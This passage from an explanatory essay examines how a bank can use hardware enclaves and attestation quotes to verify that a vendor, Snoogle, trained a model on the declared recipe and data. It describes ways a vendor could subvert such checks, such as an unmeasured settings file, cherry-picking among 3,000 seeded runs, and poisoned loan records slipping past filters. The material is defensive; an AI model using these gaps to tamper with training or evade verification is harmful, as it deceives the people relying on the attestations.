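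In Proof of Cloud, a project by companies that use enclaves, witnesses verify that a particular provider controls a particular machine and add the machine to a register. This doesn't require the owner's signature. According to the essay, checking every processor this way doesn't scale.

The bank could avoid the question by opening the cloud account itself and having Snoogle supply only the program. The bank would then know where the training runs. If Snoogle brings a secret recipe, an enclave is still useful because it can hide the recipe from the bank while attesting to what the program did. But if the bank already has its own recipe and data, it could run the training itself and wouldn't need Snoogle.

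### What the bank still has to trust

Even in a guarded data centre, trusting an attestation means trusting the chip's manufacturer. Intel and NVIDIA design the chips, certify the keys and publish the reference values. Someone who stole one of their root signing keys could make an unprotected machine look genuine, and Patidar and colleagues exclude this case too. Researchers have also found flaws in Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines that an attacker can exploit without opening the server. Manufacturers can fix many of these with updates, so the bank should accept quotes only from updated machines.

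The bank also has to trust all the measured code, which in PAL\*M's virtual machine includes a full Ubuntu operating system and standard machine-learning software. If the training program reads an extra settings file without measuring it, Snoogle can use that file to change the run and the quote will still be valid. A smaller image would be easier to check. Liu and Sharma's certificate also depends on the program that keeps the record, but it protects that program only by scrambling it, whereas an enclave uses hardware.

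If the hardware is sound, the code is trustworthy and the bank knows where the machine is, a quote like PAL\*M's establishes that Snoogle ran the declared recipe on the declared data. The hash covers every record the program read, so Snoogle can't leave out the 2,000 loans or add poisoned ones. The bank doesn't have to recompute anything, so it needs no tolerance for rounding differences between machines. But the processor will also sign a result that a faulty GPU has corrupted, because the quote records which program ran and what it produced, without checking the arithmetic.

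Undeclared updates are impossible while the weights stay in protected memory. But long runs usually stop and restart, and the checkpoints then sit on a disk that Snoogle controls. So the program has to hash each checkpoint when saving it and confirm the hash when resuming. At delivery, the bank hashes the file it receives and compares the result with the hash of the final weights, or with the hash in the quantization quote.

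Even with a perfectly secure enclave, Snoogle could try its 3,000 seeds, get 3,000 valid quotes, and show the bank only one. As with the other methods, the bank should supply the seed once the data and recipe are fixed. With an enclave, it can also check that the measured settings include that seed. To keep Snoogle from rerunning the same seed until it likes the result, the program should use exactly repeatable arithmetic, or the bank should set a deadline that leaves time for only one run.

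An enclave can help someone judge whether the recipe and data are acceptable, but it can't make that judgment itself. If Snoogle's data is secret, the bank can ask for an attestation that a particular filter processed all of it before training. PAL\*M can also attest statistics about a dataset, such as how often each word occurs. The bank would learn the result without seeing the records. However, a filter that misses 250 poisoned loans on an ordinary computer will also miss them in an enclave.
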